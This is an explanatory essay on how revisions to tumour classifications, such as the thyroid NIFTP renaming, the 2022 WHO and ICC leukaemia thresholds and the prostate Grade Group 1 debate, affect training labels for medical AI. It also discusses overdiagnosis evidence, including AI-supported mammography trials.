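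Suppose a hospital has 1,000 thyroid tumours labelled "carcinoma", and under a revised classification 100 of them are no longer carcinomas. If the revision defined a new category, a developer who counts those 100 labels as errors will wrongly conclude that the pathologists were wrong 10% of the time, and may filter out their other labels too. The opposite mistake is to treat real misreadings as correct under the old edition and train the next model on them as if they followed that edition's rules.

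In 2016, an international panel took the word "carcinoma" out of the name of a common thyroid tumour. Papillary thyroid carcinoma is named after papillae, finger-like projections of tissue, but pathologists came to diagnose it by its large, irregular, pale nuclei. Its follicular variant has similar nuclei but grows as small round sacs (follicles). The panel renamed the follicular variant tumours that have a capsule or clear edge and haven't invaded beyond it "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. Whether the pathologists who had called these tumours cancer were mistaken depends partly on what "carcinoma" referred to in their reports.

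### What the old label referred to

Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated whether people with different theories of something are talking about the same thing. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that a word like "gold" covers whatever shares an underlying nature with the samples people apply it to, even before anyone knows what that nature is. On this view, Archimedes would have been wrong to call a similar-looking metal "gold", even if no test of his time could have exposed the mistake. Saul Kripke argued similarly in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, that speakers attach a name to a kind of thing and others pick it up from them, so the name can keep its reference even if later speakers have quite wrong ideas about the kind.

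On this view, an old label can be an error even if every expert of its day would have agreed with it. The thyroid tumour gives the view some support. *The fascinating history of papillary thyroid carcinoma nuclei* (Ohori, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 1977 report on six tumours led pathologists to treat the follicular variant as a papillary carcinoma. All six were growing into the surrounding tissue. Researchers later found that such infiltrating tumours often have the BRAF V600E mutation, like ordinary papillary carcinoma, while encapsulated ones tend to have RAS mutations, which also occur in benign follicular adenomas. If those six tumours fixed what the name refers to, and the mutation is the underlying nature, then the encapsulated tumours were mislabelled from the start.

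Both conditions are doubtful. The name dates from 1960, when Lindsay used it for a subtype of follicular carcinoma. If the shared nature is how the nuclei look, the encapsulated tumours did belong in the category. Putnam's theory bases membership on what the samples have in common, but it doesn't specify which samples count or which similarity matters.

The theory fits a trained classifier even less well. Someone who learns the word "gold" from samples intends it to mean the same substance as the samples, so they can accept that a convincing lookalike isn't gold. A classifier may have no such intention. Training adjusts it to match labels, and it gives two identical images the same output whatever mutations the tumours have. It might sort tumours by mutation if the mutation leaves visible traces, but it is the developer who aims to find a hidden nature.

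Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) gives experts a larger role. Burge imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge argues that the man had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about an ailment he had defined himself. If doctors in his community had also used "arthritis" for pain in the thigh, the same man with the same history would have had a true belief about a different condition.

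This suggests that a label means what experts meant by it at the time, so a 2012 report of carcinoma is correct if the tumour met the 2012 criteria. Virginia LiVolsi, a member of the 2016 panel, took this position when a patient asked for a new review of an old case, and refused to look at the slides again. "In 2012, that was the diagnosis," LiVolsi told Titus (2016), a journalist at the pathology magazine CAP Today.

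Burge's argument depends on a community that agrees on how to use a term, and thyroid pathologists didn't agree. Ohori and colleagues describe a study in which four American and four Japanese experts all agreed on the diagnosis for only 10% of encapsulated follicular lesions. Asian pathologists often diagnosed a follicular adenoma or follicular carcinoma where Western ones diagnosed the follicular variant of papillary carcinoma, so the same tumour could have had two correct labels in the same year.

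Another difference is that the patient changes his mind when the doctor corrects him, while a classifier keeps its old category until someone retrains it. Even if "carcinoma" on the screen has its current meaning because the hospital's doctors read it that way, the model can still sort cases by a different category. Software could print a 2022 term beside a prediction learned from 2015 labels, and nobody reading the report would notice.

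Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) deals with words that never had a single referent. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that mass doesn't change with speed. In relativity, each statement is true of a different quantity. Field argues that nothing made Newton's "mass" refer to one quantity rather than the other, so it partly referred to each. On his account, a statement using the word is true if it holds for both quantities, false if it holds for neither, and otherwise has no definite truth value.

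Before 2016, "papillary carcinoma" similarly combined two ideas, a tumour with a certain kind of nucleus and a tumour that can spread. Field's rule would sort the old labels like this:

| Tumour labelled "papillary carcinoma" | Papillary-type nuclei? | Able to spread? | The old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic papillary carcinoma | Yes | Yes | True |
| Follicular variant, encapsulated but invasive | Yes | Yes | True |
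| Follicular variant, encapsulated and noninvasive | Yes | Very rarely | Neither true nor false |
| Benign nodule that a pathologist misread | No | No | False |

I would be a mistake to treat the third row as a row of errors.

A developer can keep the true labels, replace the false ones and, for noninvasive tumours, record the appearance of the nuclei and the risk of spread in separate fields. But nobody could have organised the labels this way before researchers distinguished those two properties, and a later edition of the classification may introduce other distinctions. A classifier also has to give an output for every tumour, and an output of 0.5 for a noninvasive one doesn't establish partial reference. It could equally come from disagreement among pathologists or from training on labels from different editions.

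Other philosophers start with a concept's purpose. In *Gender and Race* (2000), Sally Haslanger asks why we need a concept and which definition would best meet that need. Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that this kind of revision doesn't merely change the subject, because people can keep discussing the same topic while the range of things a word covers shifts. On this view, a committee may redefine "carcinoma" because the word leads to needless surgery, even if every old label remains correct under the old definition.

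However, a definition that spares patients surgery may not suit a researcher studying how tumours begin. A classifier reflects either purpose only if the developer builds it into the labels or the loss. Cappelen also doubts that anyone has much control over how meanings change, and thyroid pathology supports this view. Wu and Hou (2025), in *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)*, cite a meta-analysis of 92 institutions that found that the incidence of NIFTP was 9.3% in North America and 9.6% in Europe, but 2.1% in Asia. Pathologists on every continent have largely adopted the new name, according to Ohori and colleagues, but they still apply different thresholds when assessing the nuclei.

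### The panel and its 109 patients

*Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues, 2016) started from the problem of overtreatment. Most patients with the encapsulated variant were getting the same treatment as patients with ordinary thyroid cancer. The panel of 24 thyroid pathologists from seven countries worked with two endocrinologists, a surgeon, a psychiatrist and a thyroid cancer survivor, among others.

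Thirteen institutions contributed 268 tumours. The original pathologists had found no invasion in 138 of them, and those patients had not received radioactive iodine (a treatment that destroys remaining thyroid tissue) and had been followed for at least ten years. The other 130 tumours were invasive and had at least one year of follow-up.

The 24 pathologists read the scanned slides separately, without knowing the patients' outcomes. At least half of them diagnosed the encapsulated follicular variant in 105 of the 138 supposedly noninvasive tumours (76%). All 24 called the tumour benign in only one case. In *Machine learning methods for automated classification of tumors*, Böhland, Tharun and colleagues (2021) later grouped the votes by whether each diagnosis implied papillary-type nuclei. On average, 71.2% of the panel agreed with the majority, and agreement reached 80% on only 27 tumours.

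Over eight weekly teleconferences the panel agreed on criteria and discussed the 30 most disputed noninvasive cases. It excluded 28 of them: 14 whose nuclei weren't abnormal enough, 6 with invasion, 4 with too many papillae and 4 with too much solid growth. One tumour had been in the set twice, so 109 cases were left.

At a meeting in Boston in March 2015, the panel learned the outcomes. All 109 patients with noninvasive tumours were alive with no sign of disease after 10 to 26 years. Of the 101 patients with invasive tumours, 12 had an adverse event, though for 5 of them this was only a raised blood marker. Five others had distant metastases, and two of those died of the disease. Median follow-up was 3.5 years in the invasive group and 13 in the noninvasive group, so the true difference in outcomes is probably larger.

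The result is strong, but with no events among 109 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. The entry rules may also have made the group look safer than it was, because they required ten years of follow-up, which excluded anyone who died of the tumour sooner, and they excluded anyone whose relapse was treated with radioactive iodine. The panel also counted 2 recurrences among 352 noninvasive cases in earlier published studies (0.6%), which supports a low rate.

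Surgeons had also removed all of these tumours. Wu and Hou's review implies that all 109 patients had only one lobe of the thyroid removed, but the original data show that 67 did and the other 42 had the whole gland removed. The follow-up therefore supports less treatment after the tumour is removed. It doesn't show what the tumour would have done if left alone, and Nikiforov and colleagues think NIFTP is probably a precursor of the invasive form.

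The panel then looked for a name that reflected the tumour's appearance, lack of invasion, origin in a mutation and low risk, and that would translate well. Titus describes several rounds of voting, with "carcinoma in situ" and "follicular adenoma" among the candidates. The psychiatrist, Guy Maytal, persuaded many members to avoid the word "cancer" by describing how it affects patients. The panel agreed on a name the next morning. They estimated that the change would affect more than 45,000 patients a year.

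### Metastases, and a rule that changed twice

The 2016 criteria allowed papillae in less than 1% of the tumour. Most later studies found no adverse events, but Wu and Hou cite two that reported metastases or other adverse outcomes, at a rate of 6%. *Thyroseq v3, Afirma GSC, and microRNA Panels Versus Previous Molecular Tests* (Silaghi, Lozovanu and colleagues, 2021) reports rates of about 5% for spread to lymph nodes and 1% for spread to the lungs, but adds that most cohorts did not confirm them. Some patients also had a separate small papillary carcinoma, which could have been the source of the spread.

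Members of the panel responded in 2018 by excluding any tumour with well-formed papillae, hoping to keep out classic papillary carcinomas with few papillae. The evidence that this would work was mixed. *Cytomorphology of Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm with Papillary-Like Nuclear Features* (Shrestha, Ruanpeng and Hennessey, 2019) describes a study of 154 encapsulated tumours. Under the 1% rule, 10% had the BRAF V600E mutation and 3% had spread to lymph nodes. When every tumour with papillae was excluded, none of the rest had the mutation, but 3% of the noninvasive tumours still had tiny lymph node metastases. In *Are molecular tests necessary to diagnose NIFTP?*, the stricter rule removed ten tumours from the category, but some tumours without papillae carried other high-risk mutations, such as TP53.

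The WHO's 2022 classification went back to the 1% limit. *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment* attributes this to several studies that found no metastases or recurrences in tumours with so few papillae, and to one from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center that found lymph node metastases only in tumours with at least 10% papillae. A lecture from AHN (2023), a US hospital network, gives much the same reasons.

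A noninvasive tumour with papillae in 0.5% of its tissue, and otherwise typical, would have had these labels:

| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Papillary carcinoma, follicular variant |
| Panel's criteria, 2016 | NIFTP |
| Panel's revision, 2018 | Papillary carcinoma |
| WHO, 2022 | NIFTP |

A pathologist writing a report in 2019 could have used either the old rule or the 2018 revision, because the revision came from the panel and not from a new WHO edition. The 2022 classification also extended NIFTP to tumours of 1 cm or less, although the smallest in the panel's noninvasive group measured 1.1 cm. It put NIFTP in a new class of low-risk neoplasms that, according to *The 5th edition of WHO classification of tumors of endocrine organs*, "cannot be categorized as benign". If a dataset's only labels are "benign" and "malignant", neither is correct for NIFTP.

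### Discovery and decision in the same revision

Researchers found that encapsulated tumours of this kind usually have different mutations from classic papillary carcinoma, and that noninvasive ones very rarely come back after surgery. The follow-up showed that anyone who took the old label to mean that the tumour was likely to spread was wrong.

However, RAS mutations can't define NIFTP, because they also occur in its invasive counterpart, in follicular carcinoma and in benign adenomas. They are a reason to separate the encapsulated tumours from papillary carcinoma, but not to stop calling the noninvasive ones cancer. That decision depends on invasion, which pathologists could see under a microscope long before they could sequence a tumour.

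The panel still had to decide how low a risk must be before "carcinoma" is the wrong word, and where to set the limits for papillae, solid growth and abnormal nuclei. For the nuclei, it scored tumours from 0 to 3 and compared the scores with genetic results. A cut-off of 2 correctly classified 94.3% of readings on 26 new cases. Raja Seethala, who helped to develop the score, told Titus that the panel set the other criteria by consensus and had not tested them as thoroughly.

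People who accepted the same follow-up data still disagreed about the name. Sally Carty, a surgeon who admired the study, preferred "carcinoma in situ". Gerard Doherty, another surgeon, thought the study was well done but the new name was a bad thing, since surgeons had long treated these patients as low-risk. Thomas Giordano, a panel member, expected that a NIFTP would eventually harm someone, but thought this worth accepting to spare tens of thousands of people extra surgery and radioactive iodine. That is a judgement about which harms to accept, so examining slides could not have settled it.

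The discovery also depends more on the decision than it appears to. When a tumour diagnosed as NIFTP spreads, pathologists can conclude that it wasn't a NIFTP because they must have missed some invasion or a few papillae. The panel handled the two published recurrences this way, noting that a surgeon had removed one tumour incompletely and that the other might have been invasive. This reasoning fits Putnam's account, since chemists also exclude fool's gold once they can detect it. But if researchers adjust the criteria after every metastasis, the category will be harmless by definition. For a fair test, researchers would have to fix the criteria before following new patients.

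Yuri Nikiforov, who led the panel, described the revision to Titus as "a change in criteria; it's not fixing an error". This is right about most of the 109 labels, which met the criteria of their day, but it doesn't cover the 28 excluded tumours. Six of those were invasive, so calling them noninvasive was a mistake under any edition. A developer who downloaded the panel's cases would find both corrected errors and redefined categories.

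Böhland and colleagues trained models on these cases and avoided much of the problem by asking only whether a tumour had papillary-type nuclei, a criterion the 2016 revision kept. Their best model matched the panel's majority on 83.5% of 133 tumours. A neural network reached 77.4%, the same score as answering "yes" every time, though its kappa of 0.35 shows that it had learned something. Neither model can separate NIFTP from the invasive follicular variant, because that requires examining the tumour's edge. Renaming the models' "yes" output "carcinoma" would bring back the pre-2016 category without any retraining.

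### Two classifications of the same leukaemia

NIFTP has at least one current WHO definition. Some blood cancers have two current expert classifications, the WHO's fifth edition and the International Consensus Classification (ICC), both published in 2022. Several experts who had led earlier WHO volumes on blood cancer published the ICC.

The 2022 WHO and ICC classifications use different criteria to diagnose acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a fast-growing cancer of immature blood cells called blasts. Doctors distinguish AML from myelodysplastic disease, which often progresses more slowly, partly by the share of blasts in the bone marrow, and the traditional threshold for AML was 20%. Khoury, Solary and colleagues (2022), who set out the WHO scheme, dropped the threshold for most types of AML with a defining genetic change. Arber, Orazi and colleagues (2022), who set out the ICC, lowered it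 to 10% for most of these types. They also created a category called MDS/AML for many adults with 10% to 19% blasts and no defining genetic change.

| Bone marrow of an adult patient | WHO, 2022 | ICC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% blasts, NPM1 mutation | AML | Myelodysplastic syndrome |
| 15% blasts, NPM1 mutation | AML | AML |
| 15% blasts, no defining genetic change | Myelodysplastic neoplasm | MDS/AML |
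| 30% blasts, NPM1 mutation | AML | AML |

Two pathologists could agree on every cell and mutation in the first patient and still give different diagnoses. Collecting more votes wouldn't resolve the disagreement, and neither would Burge's appeal to expert usage, because experts themselves differ in usage. Future research might support one side on the NPM1 mutation, for instance by showing that patients with few blasts soon develop full leukaemia. It is less likely to reveal a natural boundary at 10% or 20%, because the share of blasts varies continuously.

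A developer can still support both classifications by recording the blast percentage and genetic results and deriving each diagnosis from them. A label of only "AML, 2023" can't be converted, and the year doesn't identify the classification, because both were in use then.

### Questions that sort a revision

Developers can use the following questions on each group of affected cases. A single revision may need different answers for different groups.

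1. Did the old label meet the criteria of its own edition? If not, it was an error whatever the revision did. The six thyroid tumours with overlooked invasion belong here.
2. Did researchers learn something new about these cases, such as a mutation or the patients' later health? If they learned nothing, the revision was a decision. If they did, find out which belief the new fact overturned. It may be a belief about the patient's risk and not about whether the tumour met the definition.
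3. Could an informed committee have accepted the new facts and kept the old category? If so, the revision includes a decision. Dissent from people who accept the evidence is a good sign of this, as in the dispute over Grade Group 1 prostate cancer.
4. Does the new boundary follow a difference that researchers can find without using the new definition? The molecular clusters of the TCGA gliomas are only weak evidence of this, because they weren't independent of the new definitions.
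5. Has another expert body drawn the boundary elsewhere, or has the same one moved it back? Either suggests that the exact line was a choice, even if the evidence justified drawing one nearby.

| Revision | Verdict | What to do with the old label |
|---|---|---|
| Oligoastrocytoma abolished after genetic tests placed most cases in one of two other types | Mostly correction | Replace it where genetic results exist, and mark the rest as unresolved |
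| Intraductal carcinoma counted in the prostate grade from 2019 | Mostly decision | Keep the 2014 grade and add the 2019 one |
| Noninvasive thyroid carcinoma renamed NIFTP | Both | Keep it, add the new label, and correct any claim about risk |
| AML thresholds changed in 2022 | Mostly decision | Keep it with the name of the classification, and store the blast count and mutations |

The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center has a practical way to record a revision that partly corrected old labels and partly defined a new category. Its pathologists review old thyroid cases only when a patient or doctor asks, and they report a change to NIFTP as an addendum to the original report, not as an amendment. A dataset can likewise keep the original label and add a new one with its date and classification edition. For many old thyroid cases, the new field will have to stay empty because pathologists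 used to sample only part of the capsule, and nobody can now rule out invasion in the rest.

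## Check whether the category predicts harm to the patient

A model can apply the current edition of a classification perfectly and still diagnose many cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Doctors can rarely tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate overdiagnosis in whole populations, using national trends or screening trials.

### More diagnoses, but no more deaths

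If a dangerous cancer becomes more common and treatment stays the same, deaths should rise some years later. When diagnoses rise and deaths don't, doctors are probably finding cancers that they used to miss and that did little harm.

The best-known example is thyroid cancer in South Korea. A national screening programme for other cancers began in 1999, and many clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the thyroid for a small extra fee. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, reported that the rate of diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed in 2011, but only 300 to 400 a year died of the disease, and that number had hardly changed in a decade. Surgeons removed some or all of the thyroid in nearly every case.

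Stable mortality doesn't prove overdiagnosis, because a real increase in disease could have coincided with better treatment. Choi and colleagues (2017) found that the Korean death rate from thyroid cancer rose until about 2004 and then fell, and a supporter of screening could credit the fall to early surgery. But to keep deaths stable despite a fifteenfold rise in dangerous cancers, treatment would have had to become about 15 times as effective in under 20 years, and nothing like that happened. In 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly advised against the scans, and Ahn and Welch (2015) reported that thyroid operations fell by 35% within a year. No change in diet or radiation could act that fast. Some of the small cancers may still have been dangerous, since thyroid cancer can take decades to kill.

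Melanoma is harder to interpret. *The Rapid Rise in Cutaneous Melanoma Diagnoses* (Welch, Mazer and Adamson, 2021) reports that the US rate of diagnosis rose sixfold in 40 years, while mortality stayed roughly level until new drugs began to lower it. The paper attributes most of the rise to more skin checks and to lower thresholds, both for taking a biopsy and for calling it melanoma. An earlier study by Welch, Woloshin and Schwartz (2005) supports this, finding that between 1986 and 2001 the biopsy rate among older Americans rose 2.5-fold and the melanoma rate 2.4-fold, with nearly all the extra melanomas at an early stage.

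In *Increasing Burden of Melanoma in the United States* (2009), Linos, Swetter and colleagues also found evidence of a real increase. Melanomas thicker than 4 mm had become more common, and rates had also risen in poorer areas, where people have less access to skin checks. Thick melanomas are rarely harmless, so closer inspection can't explain their increase. Sun exposure could have caused some of the overall increase while overdiagnosis added many thin melanomas, and the dispute is mostly about how much each contributed.

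Some of the rise in melanoma diagnoses came from a change in the labels. In a study by Frangos, Duncan and colleagues (2012), skin pathologists reread early and borderline lesions from about 20 years earlier and diagnosed more melanomas than the original pathologists had. A model trained on recent labels would learn the lower threshold for melanoma and apply it to every new patient.

US deaths from prostate cancer began to fall in the early 1990s, a few years after doctors started using the PSA test, which measures a protein from the prostate in the blood. CISNET's *Prostate Cancer* describes how a network of modelling groups used the earlier jump in diagnoses to estimate overdiagnosis, and the later fall in deaths to estimate how much screening and better treatment each contributed to that fall. Such estimates don't transfer easily between countries. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force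 notes that they depend on life expectancy, local medical practice and how much screening people have already had.

### What screening trials add

Trials avoid many of these problems because they invite people to screening at random. In the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC), most centres offered the invited men a PSA test every four years. After about nine years, 8.2% of the invited men had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, compared with 4.8% of the others, and the invited men's death rate from the disease was about 20% lower, according to *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*.

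The early gap in diagnoses between screened and unscreened men overstates overdiagnosis, because some of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms later. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that after nine years, doctors had treated 48 men for each death prevented. *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer* reports 26 men diagnosed per death prevented after 13 years and 18 after 16 years. In the Swedish city of Göteborg, the number was 9 after 22 years. The ratio falls partly because diagnoses in the unscreened group catch up and partly because the deaths that screening prevents would have occurred many years later.

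Two of the trial's centres had very different results. The rates below come from the counts that *Comparison of the Swedish and Finnish Centers in the European Randomized Study* reports after a median follow-up of 16 years.

| Centre | Extra diagnoses per 1,000 men invited | Prostate cancer deaths prevented per 1,000 men invited |
|---|---|---|
| Göteborg | 38 | 4.5 |
| Finland | 16 | 0.1 |

Göteborg had more than twice as many extra diagnoses, but its screening also prevented far more deaths. The Finnish result is compatible with anything from a 19% fall in deaths to a 19% rise. The number of extra diagnoses is therefore a poor measure of harm unless researchers also know how many deaths screening prevented.

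### How a model can match every expert and still add to overdiagnosis

Suppose 10,000 people have 100 lesions between them that meet the written criteria for cancer. Forty of the lesions will become dangerous and 60 never will. Radiologists then start using a program that helps them spot lesions on scans, and pathologists confirm every lesion the radiologists find.

| | Without the program | With the program |
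|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cancers found | 30 | 36 |
| Harmless cancers found | 20 | 50 |
| Share of the 100 lesions found | 50% | 86% |
| Findings that pathologists confirm | 100% | 100% |
| Share of diagnoses that are overdiagnosis | 40% | 58% |

The program helps doctors find six additional dangerous cancers, but it also leads them to overdiagnose 30 more patients. Every standard measure of accuracy improves or stays perfect, because the pathologists' diagnoses are the reference standard and are all correct. Many of the lesions a better detector finds are likely to be harmless, because dangerous ones tend to grow quickly and cause symptoms, while harmless ones can remain in the body for decades. Adamson and Welch's warning about expert labels applies here even though no expert has made a mistake.

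How developers test a program also affects how they count harmless lesions. In a retrospective test, they run the program on old scans and check which patients were later diagnosed with cancer. If the program flags a harmless lesion that nobody biopsied, the flag counts as a false alarm. In a clinic, a doctor would biopsy the same lesion, a pathologist would confirm cancer, and the flag would count as a success. A retrospective test can therefore miss the overdiagnosis that a program would cause in use.

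### AI in breast screening

The best evidence on AI and overdiagnosis comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

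*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also gives the counts for each group.

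| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Invasive cancers found at screening | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers found at screening | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers after two years | 420 | 355 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. That leaves 65 extra cancers after two years, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 120. Some of the 65 would have turned up at the next screening or later, and others might never have caused symptoms. Two years is too short to tell how many there are of each. In the European prostate trial, the balance between the two was still changing after 16 years.

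The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial met its stated aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but they could be due to chance.

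Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that radiologists caught at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Overdiagnosis can also raise this figure. If AI had added 65 harmless cancers to the standard group's 262 and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 77.9% (327 of 420), so more than half of the improvement could have occurred without helping any women.

medwireNews (2023) reported that commentators on the trial's interim results wanted to know whether the extra in situ cancers were overdiagnosed. In the interim analysis, about half of the extra cancers were in situ. In the full trial it was 23 of 76. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind least likely to become invasive, with three cases in each group. There were 12 more high-grade cases, which are likely to progress, and 9 more of intermediate grade, which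 they accept could add to overdiagnosis.

This is fairly reassuring about in situ cancers, though three cases per group are too few to rule out a modest increase, and pathologists differ widely in how they grade in situ cancers. But invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too, especially slow-growing ones in older women. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the lowest grade. Hernström and colleagues discuss overdiagnosis mainly for in situ disease and don't address these invasive cancers. However, radiologists with AI support also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the standard group, and finding those early is probably useful.

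Later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers found with AI are harmless or only diagnosed earlier. If AI only finds the same cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds, and the two groups' totals should converge. This comparison works only if the standard group continues without AI. If both groups get AI-supported screening, radiologists will find the harmless cancers in both, and the excess will disappear although the overdiagnosis remains. Even perfect follow-up would measure only the overdiagnosis that AI adds, because the trial has no unscreened group.

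Larger studies without random assignment have found similar increases in detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises two of them. In the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, and they called back a similar share of women for more tests either way. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, and the share of tumours measuring 1 cm or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. Both earlier detection and overdiagnosis would be expected to increase the share of small tumours.

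The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* ran Google's program on 115,973 old mammograms and followed the women's records for 39 months. The program flagged 25% of the interval cancers that radiologists had missed. This is better evidence of usefulness than a higher detection rate, because most interval cancers cause symptoms. But nobody acted on the flags, so the study can't show how many harmless cancers the program would have added.

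A newer version of a program may agree better with radiologists without finding more of the cancers they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version. Some interval cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram, so no program could have found them all. But a developer who tested the update only on cancers found at screening would have reported an improvement without learning that the newer version did no better on interval cancers.

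None of these studies can show whether AI saves lives. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews work published up to 2025, found no trial that had reported data on deaths.

### Should Grade Group 1 be called cancer?

Doctors know more about untreated prostate cancer because many men with a low-grade tumour choose active surveillance. These men have regular PSA tests, scans and biopsies, and are treated only if the disease progresses. Healio's *Long-term data support active surveillance as effective strategy for prostate cancer* (2024) describes a study of men with favourable-risk cancers who chose surveillance. After ten years, fewer than 2% had metastases and fewer than 1% had died of the disease.

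Those results are one reason some specialists want to stop calling Grade Group 1 (GG1) cancer. In CAP Today's *Experts debate the pros and cons of a 'noncancer' nomenclature change* (2025), the pathologist Ming Zhou argues for a new name. About 40% of patients with a low-risk cancer choose immediate surgery or radiotherapy, which can damage urinary and sexual function, and Zhou thinks they rush into treatment because of the word "cancer". Zhou accepts that GG1 is cancer under the microscope, but thinks a name like "prostatic neoplasm" would lead to better decisions.

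Rajal Shah, another pathologist, argues for keeping the word "cancer". GG1 invades the surrounding tissue as higher grades do, and shares many of their genetic changes. One tumour can also contain both GG1 and a higher grade, so a report might have to call only part of it cancer. Shah expects some men to skip their check-ups if doctors tell them they don't have cancer. Most specialists seem to agree, since 82% of 196 respondents to a Genitourinary Pathology Society survey opposed the change.

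Zhou and Shah agree about GG1 when a pathologist has examined the whole prostate after surgery. Shah notes that in a study of more than 14,000 such men, none died of the disease or had it in their lymph nodes, and Shah would accept a new name in that setting. But by then the surgeon has removed the prostate, so the new name cannot spare the patient an operation. The decision whether to operate follows the biopsy, when the needles may have missed a more dangerous tumour.

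A study by Patel, Barocas and colleagues shows how often other findings point to such a tumour. It used registry data on 117,162 men with GG1 on biopsy and no sign of spread beyond the prostate. *Biopsy grade alone may underestimate risk in GG1 prostate cancer* (Clarke, 2025) gives the main figures. When the researchers took PSA and tumour size into account, 9% of the men had favourable intermediate-risk disease, 3% had unfavourable intermediate-risk disease and 4% had high-risk disease. Together, these groups made up about one man in six. In the high-risk group, 4.7% died of prostate cancer, slightly more than the 4.0% among men with unfavourable intermediate-risk cancers of a higher grade. After adjustment for other differences, the high-risk group's risk of dying of prostate cancer was 3.6 times that of men with low-risk GG1.

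Clarke also reports that 867 of the high-risk men (60%) had worse disease than expected when pathologists examined the removed prostate. Since 867 is 19% of the 4,539 high-risk men, the 60% must refer to those who had surgery. Surgeons don't choose patients at random, so the share could be lower among the high-risk men who didn't have surgery.

Jonathan Shoag, a senior member of the team, concludes in NewYork-Presbyterian's *Not All Low-Grade Prostate Cancers Are Low Risk* (2025) that attempts to rename GG1 are misguided. The data support the narrower conclusion that doctors shouldn't rename a cancer based on its biopsy grade alone. A committee could limit the new name to men whose PSA and tumour size also indicate low risk, who make up about 85% of men with GG1 biopsies.

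A grading model is limited to the tissue in the biopsy, so it could assign GG1 to exactly the right slides and still not detect a tumour the needle missed. Even when the grade is correct, patients who share it can have very different risks. *Adaption of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center Nomograms*, a Swedish study, gives the example of two men in their sixties with the same Gleason score of 4+3, both classed as intermediate risk. One had cancer in 1 of 12 biopsy cores and a PSA of 0.5, and his predicted risk of dying of prostate cancer within ten years was 0.47%. The other had cancer in all 12 cores and a PSA of 11, and his predicted risk was 19%.

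### Would a new name save lives?

Opponents of renaming worry mainly about men who would stop going to check-ups. In 2026, Vickers, Cooperberg and colleagues published a model in JAMA Oncology comparing this risk with a possible benefit. If GG1 were no longer called cancer, men and their doctors might worry less about overdiagnosis, so more men would have PSA tests and doctors would catch more dangerous cancers. According to UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate 'cancer' still be called cancer?*, the model's main estimate is that extra screening would prevent 2,835 US deaths a year and missed check-ups would cause 452, a net reduction of nearly 2,400 deaths.

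The result depends heavily on how many more men would choose screening. If the benefit is proportional to the rise in screening, renaming would still save lives with only 16% of the assumed rise, since 452 is 16% of 2,835. If missed check-ups caused twice as many deaths, renaming would need 32% of the assumed rise to save lives. The conclusion therefore holds even if the assumed rise is much too large, but not if a new name hardly affects screening.

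The assumed effect is large. About 36,000 American men die of prostate cancer each year, so 2,835 is roughly 8% of the total. Inviting men to screening reduced deaths by about 20% in the European trial as a whole and by 36% in Göteborg. At those rates, between 22% and 40% of men would have to go from no screening to regular screening because of the name change to reduce deaths by 8%. This calculation is crude because not every invited man attended, but it suggests the main estimate is optimistic.

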